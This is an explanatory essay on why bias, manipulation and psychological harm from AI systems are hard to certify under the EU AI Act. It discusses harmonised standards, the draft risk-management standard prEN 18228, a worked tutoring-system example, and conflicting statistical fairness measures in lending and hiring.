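# Why bias, manipulation and psychological harm from AI are hard to certify by testing

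## What a compliance test needs and which AI harms it covers

European product law requires makers of many goods, including toys and medical devices, to show before sale that their products meet legal requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and extends this procedure to certain AI systems. It also widens the procedure's purpose beyond safety to include respect for fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, describe this as the first attempt to bring fundamental rights into a product-safety scheme.

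Three harms are hard to test under that scheme. An AI system may treat groups of people unequally (bias), steer people in ways that bypass their own judgement (manipulation), or worsen the mental health of people who use it heavily (psychological harm). The extent of each harm depends on who uses the system, in what setting and for how long, and specialists disagree on what to count.

### An appliance on the test bench

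An electric kettle with a metal body poses a specific hazard, electric shock, with a known cause. If the insulation fails, the metal becomes live and current flows through the hand that touches it. To test for this, a laboratory switches the kettle on and measures the current that flows from the metal to earth through a circuit that imitates the electrical resistance of a human body. A technical standard sets the circuit, the test conditions and the highest current allowed, and a kettle below that limit passes. Another laboratory testing another kettle from the same production line should get nearly the same result, so one certificate can cover every kettle of that design.

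The EU has built its New Legislative Framework, a common template for product laws, around tests of this kind. The legislation sets only the goals, known as essential requirements, and private standards bodies write the technical detail. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A manufacturer who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat the corresponding legal requirements as met. Harmonised standards are formally voluntary, but a firm that doesn't follow them must prove its compliance by other means, and Gornet and Maxwell cite a legal opinion at the EU's Court of Justice that no manufacturer would take that commercial risk.

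The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product, which allows it to be sold throughout the single market. No government office approves the product first. Breast implants and glucose monitors with serious defects have carried the mark.

### From classification to CE mark

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before sale only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a system can fall into that class. The first, under existing product law, is that the AI is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product already needs an assessment by an outside body. The second is that its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, law enforcement and some other fields. A provider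 (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) can still exempt a listed system by concluding that it performs only a narrow procedural task or otherwise has no material influence on a decision. The provider makes that judgement itself but must document and register it.

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. In Gornet and Maxwell's summary, the risk that remains after safeguards must be reduced to a "reasonable" level, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for this. Harmonised standards should supply the detail. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies,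 to write these standards on ten subjects that match the legal requirements.

Who carries out the assessment depends on the use. For every listed use except biometrics, including hiring, education and credit, the provider assesses its own system, whether or not harmonised standards exist. Providers of biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise they must use a notified body, usually a private organisation designated by a member state. For AI inside a regulated product, the provider follows the procedure in that product's law and adds the AI Act's requirements to it.

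Self-assessment keeps the administrative burden down, as intended. Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) object in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* that self-assessment contradicts basic principles of independent oversight, given the stakes in schools, workplaces and courts. Whoever does the assessment, the provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark.

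### The 2026 amendments

No provider has to do any of this yet. The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect a week before that date. It delayed the rules for listed uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. A type of system on the market before the relevant date can stay on sale without an assessment until its design changes significantly.

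The regulation's recitals, which give its reasons, attribute the delay to late standards and guidance and to member states' slowness in setting up supervisory authorities. The law firm Cooley treats the missing standards as the main reason for the delay to the listed uses. CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's deadline of April 2025, and told Euronews (2025) that month that the work would run into 2026. In October 2025 they decided that a draft with a positive result in its consultation round could skip the final vote, and that any comments would wait for the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) presents this shortcut as exceptional and temporary.

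One harmonised standard, EN 18286, has been published so far. It appeared in July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the others were still in development that month. They include the standard on risk management, which was released as a draft for comment in May.

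The standards bodies are late with texts on cybersecurity and record-keeping as well as on bias, so the delay does not prove that the harms are untestable. The subject of the one finished standard is more informative. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, which covers how the company organises its work. An auditor can check that a company has a procedure for examining its training data, but one would not expect a management standard to limit how much bias or distress the finished product may cause.

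### What a pass-or-fail test presupposes

In the social sciences, a construct is something we want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as fairness, manipulation or dependence. A proxy is an observable quantity that we measure in its place, and construct validity is how well the proxy captures the construct. In the kettle test, the construct is the danger of shock and the proxy is the current through the measuring circuit. Validity is high because current through the body causes the injury.

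Besides a valid proxy, a pass mark requires agreement on what the test is meant to measure. The product tested must be the same as the product in use, and the test conditions must resemble those in which people use it. The effect must appear before the test ends, and someone with the authority to set the limit must have done so.

People agree on what an electric shock is, but fairness has many technical definitions, some of which cannot hold at the same time. A provider can therefore pass under one definition and fail under another. Gornet and Maxwell expect providers to publish whichever measure makes them look best. It is similarly hard to define the point at which persuasion becomes manipulation, or to say whether hours of daily use amount to dependence or enjoyment.

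A proxy can mislead even when people agree on what it should measure. The US standards institute NIST has compared ways of scoring how evenly face-recognition software performs across groups of people. One approach averages the error rates of all groups. Suppose four groups have error rates of 1, 1, 1 and 9 per cent. The average is 3 per cent, the same as for a system with a 3 per cent error rate in every group, so it doesn't show that one group is served much worse. Comparing the best group with the worst does show this, but Gornet and Maxwell report that a slight change in the parameters can then produce a totally different score.

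AI systems are also hard to test because providers keep revising them, whereas a kettle does not change after it leaves the factory. Under the 2026 amendments, products already on the market when the rules start must fully comply once their design changes significantly. Someone still has to decide when a series of small updates amounts to a significant change.

Gornet and Maxwell argue that fixed performance limits, like those for fire resistance, are nearly impossible to write for AI today, because AI systems are probabilistic and their response to a test depends on the situation and the training data. Their point about probability seems the weaker one, since engineers already certify some safety components by their error rate, and a tester can put the same question to a chatbot a thousand times and count the bad answers. Dependence on the situation is a harder problem. The European Parliament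 and Council acknowledge that harmful bias can also result from the actions of deployers, the organisations that use a system. An employer may use a hiring tool on applicants unlike any the provider tested it on, and a laboratory cannot sample from workplaces that have not yet bought the tool.

A test also has to last long enough for the harm to appear. In the kettle test, the current flows at once. Many of the AI harms covered here are diffuse, meaning they spread over many people or a long time, are often small or rare for each person, and involve no single visible failure of the product. A companion chatbot, which people use for a continuing personal or emotional relationship, might deepen a user's isolation over a year while every conversation looks kind, and a two-week trial would find nothing wrong.

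Gornet and Maxwell argue that no standard can legitimately set a threshold for unfairness, because that would mean deciding how much discrimination to tolerate. In their view, regulators and judges have to decide this case by case. Every fire-resistance limit also tolerates some fires, and engineers have made such value judgements for a century without much protest. But discrimination differs in law. An applicant whom an employer rejects because of her ethnic origin has her own legal claim, even if the results are fair on average across the other applicants.

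It also matters who would choose the number. Companies with the resources to send experts dominate the standards committees, according to Berendt and colleagues, and neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto the result. The European Commission (2025) wrote in a letter that it "is not responsible for the content they produce" and can only endorse or refuse a finished draft. Yet the Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and has stressed how much control the Commission has over them. The European Ombudsman, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), pressed for more openness in the drafting. The Ombudsman found no maladministration in the Commission's oversight, and judged that standards receive a meaningful review before approval.

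If standards set no thresholds, as Gornet and Maxwell recommend, the provider must still judge that the remaining risk is low enough. For most listed uses, the provider also assesses its own compliance. A regulator or court may overrule the provider's judgement after people have used the product.

### Which harms reach a test

Bias, manipulation and psychological harm fall under different parts of EU law, and only some forms of bias routinely go through conformity assessment.

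| Harm | Main legal route | Conformity assessment before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in hiring, credit, education and other listed uses | High-risk requirements, from 2 December 2027 | Yes, mostly by the provider itself |
| Bias in systems that are not high-risk | Discrimination law | No |
| Manipulation | Ban on certain practices; duties on general-purpose models | Not for the ban or the model duties |
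| Psychological effects of ordinary chatbots | Duty to disclose that the user is dealing with a machine | No |
| Psychological effects of feeds on very large platforms | Platform law | No |

Of the three harms, the procedure covers bias most firmly. Providers of high-risk systems must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or to damage health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty does not apply outside the high-risk class. The recitals of the 2026 amendments give the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences, where bias can exclude whole groups from a service. The amendments allow the makers and users of such software to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to look for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the amendments do not require anyone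 to look.

Article 5 of the Act has banned certain harmful manipulative practices since February 2025, but no certificate exists to show that a system complies. Since August 2025, the Act has also placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A code of practice explains these duties and lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most capable models should assess. The code gives no presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards can confer, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

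An ordinary chatbot, sold for conversation or general help, is not high-risk. One built into a toy might enter the class through product law if it counted as a safety component. Since the 2026 amendments, that means a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people or property. A chatbot that makes a child unhappily attached to it has not malfunctioned in any obvious sense, and may be doing what its designers wanted. Medical law offers a narrower route, since a chatbot that its maker sells as a treatment for depression may count as a medical device and so be checked by an outside assessor, while the same software sold as a friend would not. When a very large platform has AI built into it, as in social media feeds, the examination starts from the risk assessments and audits already required by the Digital Services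 Act, the EU's platform law.

Whether a harm must be tested for is a separate question from whether it can be. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a general image generator if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. This is quite testable, because a tester can run a fixed set of requests and count the prohibited images that result. Yet the Act requires no certificate for it and relies on enforcement against offenders. By contrast, bias in hiring will go through conformity assessment from December 2027, although nobody has settled which measure of fairness to use or what score is good enough.

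Testing companion chatbots for the risk of dependence faces both obstacles. Legislators could remove the legal one by adding these chatbots to Annex III, which would require providers to assess that risk before sale. Providers would still need an agreed definition of dependence, a trial long enough for it to develop, and a limit set by an outside party.

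## How draft European standards turn rights and wellbeing into risk criteria

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risk, and a harmonised standard is meant to specify how. The standards associations CEN and CENELEC released the candidate, prEN 18228, for comment in May as *AI Risk Management* (2026). It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so bias in hiring and distress in a classroom would go through the same procedure as an electrical fault.

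According to its cover page, the text is a draft that "is not a European Standard" and may change without notice. The working group finished it in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission for review, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). National standards bodies then opened it to public comment at different times. Finland's SFS (2026) took comments from 10 May to 9 July, and Germany's DIN lists a comment period from 11 September to 11 November in *AI Risk Management* (2026). Publication is planned for 30 March 2027, eight months before the rules for listed uses begin.

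The draft standards could still change a lot. The quality management standard, since published as EN 18286, failed its first consultation in January 2026 because too few national members voted for it, and ETUC counted 1,288 comments for the drafters to work through. Until the Commission cites prEN 18228 in the Official Journal, a provider who follows it gains no presumption of conformity.

### From hazard to residual risk

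The draft borrows its method from product safety and, like the AI Act, defines risk by probability and severity. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry that reproduces most of the draft's definitions, gives the terms this definition builds on. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a kettle's live metal body. A hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to the hazard, such as when someone touches the kettle. A risk scenario is the sequence of events that connects the two, such as the insulation wearing through after years of use.

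For each scenario, the provider estimates its probability and severity (risk estimation) and compares the result with criteria it set in advance (risk evaluation). If the risk is too high, the provider adds safeguards (risk control) and estimates again. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. The provider must also judge all the residual risks together and consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose.

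The drafters adapted their definition of harm from an international safety guide, which covers injury to health and damage to property or the environment. The draft adds interference with fundamental rights, and counts damage to property or the environment only where it can affect someone's health or rights. An interference need not leave anyone worse off. In the drafters' example, a person who reads someone else's personal information without consent interferes with their privacy even if it has no further consequences. The effect may be psychological, societal or economic, and the person affected need not know about it.

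This broad definition covers wrongs that a safety engineer would miss, such as covert surveillance, but it fits poorly with a formula built on probability. Engineers can estimate how often a kettle will give someone a shock. But school software that stores every pupil's answers arguably affects every pupil's right to data protection each time it runs. The probability of interference is then 100 per cent, so the assessment depends on whether the interference is justified.

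The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which no one may limit in any circumstances, from qualified rights, which the law allows to be limited under certain conditions. An interference with a qualified right can therefore be both certain and lawful. It is hard to see what probability above zero a provider could record as acceptable for interference with an absolute right.

### Criteria without levels

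The scope clause of prEN 18228 requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", meaning rules for deciding when the remaining (residual) risk is low enough, but the draft sets no acceptable levels. According to its contents list, management first adopts a policy, and the provider then uses it to set criteria for each residual risk and for the total residual risk.

The draft standard sets no single figure because none would suit all the uses it has to cover, which include exam marking, credit scoring and border control. It also leaves room for other standards or laws to require more specific methods.

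An auditor can check whether a provider has criteria and has applied them, but has little basis for challenging criteria that look too lax. The draft defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". It describes consultation as useful for bringing in different views when a provider sets its criteria, and it names advocacy groups, ombudspersons and independent experts among those who can represent affected people. None of them can supply a figure for what society accepts, and they may well disagree.

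Two annexes address this difficulty. Annex C, about five pages on fundamental rights, includes parts on how their protection varies and on setting acceptability criteria for interferences with them. Annex D is one page on the objective evidence behind such criteria. Both annexes are "informative", which in a standard means they are guidance. A provider must have criteria, but it can depart from the specific guidance on setting them for rights and still claim to comply.

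The draft defines objective evidence broadly, as data that support "the existence or verity of something", which a provider can obtain by observation, measurement, testing or other means. A teacher's notes on a discouraged pupil therefore count, as does an error rate. A note on severity adds that the definition of severity does not imply a numerical measure, so providers need not claim false precision. But the definition of objective evidence sets no minimum quality, so a provider's own satisfaction survey meets it as easily as a year-long trial with a comparison group.

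Providers must also take account of the state of the art, which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice. This need not include the latest research if it is still experimental. Engineers use the term in much the same way elsewhere, and this definition spares companies from redesigning a product after every new paper. Accepted practice for electrical insulation rests on a century of recorded failures, but much of the relevant evidence on how automated feedback affects a child's motivation is recent research. A provider could reasonably read the definition as permission to leave that research out.

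### A tutoring system, field by field

A hypothetical tutoring system sets and marks weekly maths exercises for 14-year-olds. Its marks are mostly accurate, but it may discourage some pupils. The system is high-risk under the AI Act because it evaluates what students have learned. The draft treats everyone under 18 as part of a vulnerable group. The provider's file might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
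|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Mark weekly exercises and choose the next ones | The provider's specification |
| Foreseeable misuse | Teachers use the marks to sort pupils into ability groups | Interviews with schools |
| Hazard | Marks that are too low; curt comments on wrong answers | Comparison with teachers' marking |
| Risk scenario | A pupil gets low marks for weeks, decides she is bad at maths and stops trying | Teachers' experience |
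| Hazardous situation | A pupil with little confidence works alone and no teacher looks at her marks | Usage records, though these don't show confidence |
| Harm | Psychological harm, or interference with the right to education | Medical and legal judgement |
| Probability | Unknown | No source before wide use |
| Severity | Unknown | No agreed scale |
| Acceptability criterion | A limit for each grade of severity | The provider's own policy |
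| Risk control | Gentler comments; a teacher reviews every low mark | Design decision |
| Residual risk | Unknown | Depends on the two missing entries |

A test can measure how often the hazard occurs. Suppose three teachers mark 1,000 pieces of work, and the system gives 4 per cent of them a lower grade than any of the three did. Another laboratory could repeat the test and get a similar figure. But the test can't measure how many of the undermarked pupils become discouraged. Some won't, and some pupils whom the system marks correctly will become discouraged anyway.

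A pilot could measure discouragement directly. Suppose 2,000 pupils use the system for a term and 2,000 similar pupils do not. At the end, 60 of the users (3 per cent) and 50 of the others (2.5 per cent) report that they have given up on maths. The estimated effect is the difference, half a percentage point. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 points fewer discouraged pupils to 1.5 points more, and allowing for pupils in the same class influencing each other would widen it further. If 400,000 pupils later use the product, the best estimate is 2,000 additional discouraged pupils, but the data are also compatible with 6,000 more or 2,000 fewer. A provider that ran the pilot without a comparison group would report 3 per cent, most of which is unrelated to its product.

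Suppose the provider nonetheless enters a probability of 5 in 1,000. Its criteria accept minor harm in up to 10 users per 1,000 and serious harm in up to 1 per 10,000. If the provider classes discouragement as minor, the system passes with half the allowance unused. If the provider classes it as serious, the risk is fifty times the limit and the system fails. The pilot ended too soon to show whether discouragement would last a fortnight or lead a pupil to drop the subject and with it a career in engineering. An auditor would find criteria fixed in advance and correct arithmetic, but would have no number from outside the company to check them against.

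The exercise still helped the provider notice that curt comments may hurt and that no teacher sees the low marks. The provider can fix both problems without knowing how many pupils they affect. It can also test parts of the fix, for instance by checking whether teacher review reduces undermarking from 4 per cent to 1 per cent.

### Competence and legitimacy

Critics object both to the method and to the people who apply it. The objection to the method concerns proportionality, the test European courts use to decide whether someone may limit a qualified right. Broadly, a court asks whether the measure has a legitimate aim and helps achieve it, whether a less intrusive measure would work as well, and whether the burden on the person is fair given the benefit.

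A threshold cannot replace those questions, because the same rate of harm can be defensible in one case and not in another. Suppose the tutoring system discourages 5 pupils in 1,000. That may be defensible if the alternative is no help with maths, but not if rewording the comments would prevent it without any drawback. Risk management has something similar to the question about less intrusive means, since prEN 18228 includes a hierarchy of risk controls and calls for the provider to look for ways to reduce risk. But the formula has no counterpart to the final balancing, because that step weighs one person's right against a benefit that may go to someone else.

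Gornet and Maxwell think regulators and judges should set unfairness thresholds, a view that applies with more force when a company sets the threshold itself. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about who writes the standards. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work, and that because the standards have legal effect, the minutes and participants' affiliations should be public. The European Commission replied in February 2026 that standardisation is a private, market-driven activity based on consensus.

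The Commission also disputed the charge of dominance, citing a survey of the drafting committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. ETUC reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants answered, and cautions that the sample may not be representative. Outsiders cannot easily check the result because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and its code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's affiliation without consent.

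Four European organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, the environment and trade unions, have a guaranteed place in the process, but only national standards bodies can vote. The small-business organisation chairs the working group responsible for prEN 18228. According to a training presentation by CEN and CENELEC (2026), the four organisations sit as observers on technical committees and as experts in working groups, and they can attach opinions that voters see during a ballot. Limited funding restricts their role further. The European Commission gives ETUC, the trade union organisation, an average of €366,000 a year for all its standardisation work, including AI.

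The Commission's defence on competence partly supports the critics. The Commission argues that turning law into specifications requires "highly technical profiles and industry expertise". This is true for logging formats and cybersecurity, but much less so for deciding how much discouragement a school may accept. The dozen or so officials who reviewed the drafts in February 2025 came from the Commission's digital department and its Joint Research Centre.

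They did find faults, including requirements at the wrong level of detail. The Commission also rejected an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for the quality management rules because its concept of risk differed fundamentally from the Act's. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament and member states can lodge a formal objection, but the Commission decides what happens next.

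The checklist for the final review may cause trouble for prEN 18228. Under the checklist, a standard should have reproducible tests, wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements on the product and its design rather than on the company's competence or resources. The draft is far from that kind of standard, since it has a clause on the competence of personnel and leaves the acceptable level of risk to the provider. The Commission may well apply the checklist loosely here, because the Act itself requires a risk management process.

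In November 2026, the European Ombudsman cleared the Commission of maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that the Commission is working to bring more civil society groups into the standard-setting process. The Court of Justice has ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The Ombudsman's letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, notes that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission interprets the ruling as not covering drafts either. The full German edition of the draft standard prEN 18228 costs at least €173.40 from DIN.

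### Three defences of the draft

The draft standard prEN 18228 borrows from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, and from a related guide. ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk without specifying levels. Regulators have worked with that arrangement for years, so defenders of the draft can argue that a standard without numbers is not inherently unreasonable.

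The comparison with medical devices holds for the procedure but much less well for the evidence. Infection and device failure have clinical definitions, and hospitals record how often they occur. The law requires a clinical evaluation, and an outside body examines most devices above the lowest risk class. The patient who bears the risk is also usually the one who may benefit. A provider of a tutoring system, by contrast, assesses itself and has no equivalent records of discouragement. The system may also help most pupils while harming a few. Even so, some dangerous devices, such as defective breast implants, have passed the medical procedure.

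Another defence is that the draft accepts qualitative evidence, which answers the complaint about false precision because nobody has to invent a probability. A provider could report that pupils and teachers in twelve schools described curt comments as humiliating, judge the risk unacceptable, and rewrite the comments. Interviews are good at finding a harm and explaining how it comes about, but they don't readily show that it is rare enough to accept, which a provider must establish in order to sell. They also make the verdict harder to reproduce, because two honest assessors can disagree about the same interviews.

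The third defence is that some organisations using AI systems must make their own assessment in addition to the provider's. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They describe how and how often they will use it, who may be affected, what harm could follow, who will oversee it, and what they will do if things go wrong. In December 2025 Denmark's national human rights institute and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law published a guide to these assessments. According to ETUC's summary, the guide says an organisation should discuss the severity and likelihood of harm with affected people and rights experts, and publish its findings.

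The school's assessment repairs one weakness of testing before sale, because the school can notice that many of its pupils are learning in a second language or that no teacher has time to review the marks. The school can also judge proportionality properly, since it knows what it would do without the system. But the assessment has no pass mark either, and a school is even less able than the provider to estimate a small effect on motivation. Families who buy the same tutor for use at home carry out no assessment, because the Act does not treat personal use as deployment.

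### Duties after sale

Because so much is unknown before sale, much depends on what providers learn afterwards. Post-market monitoring means collecting and reviewing experience with a system in use, so that the provider can correct it quickly. The draft has a clause that sets out steps for doing this. The tutoring company would have records from hundreds of thousands of pupils, and could see who stops logging in after a run of low marks. It could also compare schools that adopted gentler comments early with those that adopted them late. This would be much better evidence than the pilot, but pupils would bear the risk while the company gathered it.

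Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, within fifteen days in most cases and ten after a death under the Act as adopted. An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
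- serious harm to property or the environment

The Commission issued draft guidance and a reporting template in 2025, and consultation on them closed on 7 November, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

The word "indirectly" helps cover some psychological harm. A pupil's breakdown after months of humiliating feedback could qualify if someone connected the two. But two thousand pupils who give up on maths would probably trigger no report, because none of them has suffered serious harm to health, the software has worked as designed, and the incident has no specific date. If those pupils were mostly girls, or mostly from one ethnic group, the provider might have a breach of discrimination law to report, but only if it had compared the groups.

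## Bias: what the metrics show and how discrimination is proved

Bias is easier to measure than manipulation or psychological harm because comparing groups is largely a matter of counting. If a lender's software refuses 30 per cent of one group and 15 per cent of another, anyone with the records can quickly calculate those rates, and a second analyst will get the same figures. It is harder to decide which figures ought to be equal.

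### Measures of equal treatment

Take software that predicts which loan applicants will default. A is the applicant's group. Y is 1 if the applicant would in fact default and 0 if not. Ŷ is 1 if the software flags the applicant as a likely defaulter, in which case the lender refuses the loan. Computer scientists have proposed many fairness measures for such a system, but most of the argument concerns these:

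- Demographic parity: the software flags the same share of each group. P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=b).
- Equalised odds: the software flags the same share of each group's defaulters, and also the same share of each group's good payers. P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=b), for y = 0 and y = 1.
- Predictive parity: a flag is correct equally often in each group. P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A=b).

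Checking demographic parity requires only the lender's decisions. The other measures also require knowing who would have repaid, which the lender never learns about the people it refuses.

American employment regulators use a looser version of demographic parity, the four-fifths rule. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 men and 40 women advance. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8, which just meets the rule.

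The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". The ratio of selection rates does not reflect how many people were considered. If a small firm selects 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, its ratio of 0.75 fails, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. If a large employer selects 50 per cent of 100,000 men and 45 per cent of 100,000 women, its ratio of 0.9 passes, although it selects 5,000 fewer women than men. The federal guidelines let regulators discount the small firm's result and pursue the large employer's.

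### Why the measures conflict

Let p be a group's base rate, here the share of its members who would default. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of defaulters the software misses, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of good payers it wrongly flags. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, drew attention to the equation that links them:

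FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN would default, and the software correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N good payers gives the false positive rate.

Suppose the PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.2 in both groups, but half of group A would default and only a fifth of group B would.

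| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct (PPV) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of defaulters missed (FNR) | 20% | 20% |
| Share of good payers flagged (FPR) | 20% | 5% |

Predictive parity holds, since four flags in five are correct in either group. Equalised odds fails, because a good payer in group A is four times as likely to be refused a loan as a good payer in group B. The lender approves 500 people from group A and 800 from group B, a ratio of 0.625. It would therefore fail the four-fifths rule if that rule applied to loans.

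An engineer could bring group A's false-positive rate down to 5 per cent by flagging fewer people. But if 80 per cent of flags must still be correct, the formula shows that the software would catch only 100 of group A's defaulters instead of 400. Or the engineer could build a better model for group A that still catches 400 defaulters but wrongly flags only 25 good payers. Both error rates would then match group B's, but predictive parity would fail because 94 per cent of flags would be correct in group A and 80 per cent in group B.

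Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same base rate or the predictions are perfect.

These results grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* (2016) that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. COMPAS's maker replied that a high score was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were roughly right, but they used different measures.

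The choice between the measures is a moral one, so more data would not have settled that dispute. Equal false-positive rates protect people who would repay but belong to a group with many defaulters. Predictive parity lets a loan officer interpret a flag the same way for every group. Demographic parity gives each group loans at the same rate, but where groups default at different rates, the lender must refuse more people who would repay or lend to more who won't, and a borrower who defaults is left with the debt.

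Andrew Bell and colleagues accept the mathematics but argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that the measures are often compatible if approximate equality is enough. That is plausible when base rates are close. With base rates of 22 and 20 per cent, the false-positive rates in the example would be 5.6 and 5 per cent, and few people would sue over that difference. A provider can calculate how serious the conflict is for its own applicants, and should probably do so before concluding that fairness is impossible.

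Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, doubts that most of the measures are requirements of fairness. He imagines people who each hold a coin with a known bias, and a forecaster who predicts heads or tails from that bias alone. The forecaster treats nobody unfairly, but if the people are split between two rooms with different mixes of coins, the error rates in the two rooms will differ. Hedden thinks calibration is the only one of the usual measures that could be necessary for fairness. Calibration, which is related to predictive parity, requires, for example, that about 30 per cent of the people in each group who are given a 30 per cent risk of defaulting do default.

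One might accept the argument for coins but object that a credit score, unlike a coin's bias, is an estimate from whatever records the lender holds. Those records may be much thinner for recent immigrants than for people born in the country.

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Ben Green (2022) argues for examining the decision a prediction informs as well as the prediction itself. If the lender offers flagged applicants a smaller loan instead of refusing them, a wrong flag does less damage, and it matters less that one group receives more wrong flags. An assessor who looks only at the software's error rates would miss that improvement.

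### Bad labels, missing data and small groups

All these calculations take the outcome Y as given, but in hiring Y is often somebody's opinion. Suppose half of a company's men and half of its women are good at their jobs, but managers recognise all the good men and only four in five of the good women, so they rate 50 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women as good. A tool that reproduces these ratings exactly makes no errors when measured against them, so it satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity. It also meets the four-fifths rule, because the rate for women is 0.8 times the rate for men.

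In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported racial bias in software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs as a proxy for medical need. Because less money was spent on black patients than on equally sick white patients, it underestimated black patients' need. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of black patients selected for extra help from 18 to 47 per cent. The researchers discovered the bias by comparing the software's scores with patients' chronic illnesses. A tester who checked only how well the software predicted costs would have found little wrong.

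Data on people's groups are often missing too, because applicants need not state their ethnic origin and many don't. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to one group. Suppose a tool selects 90 of 200 applicants known to be black, or 45 per cent, and the most successful group's rate is 50 per cent, giving an impact ratio of 0.9. If another 100 applicants did not state their race, and all of them were black and were rejected, the rate would be 90 out of 300 and the ratio 0.6. If all 100 were selected instead, the ratio would be about 1.27. Neither extreme is likely, but readers can't tell from the published figure of 0.9 how wide the range is.

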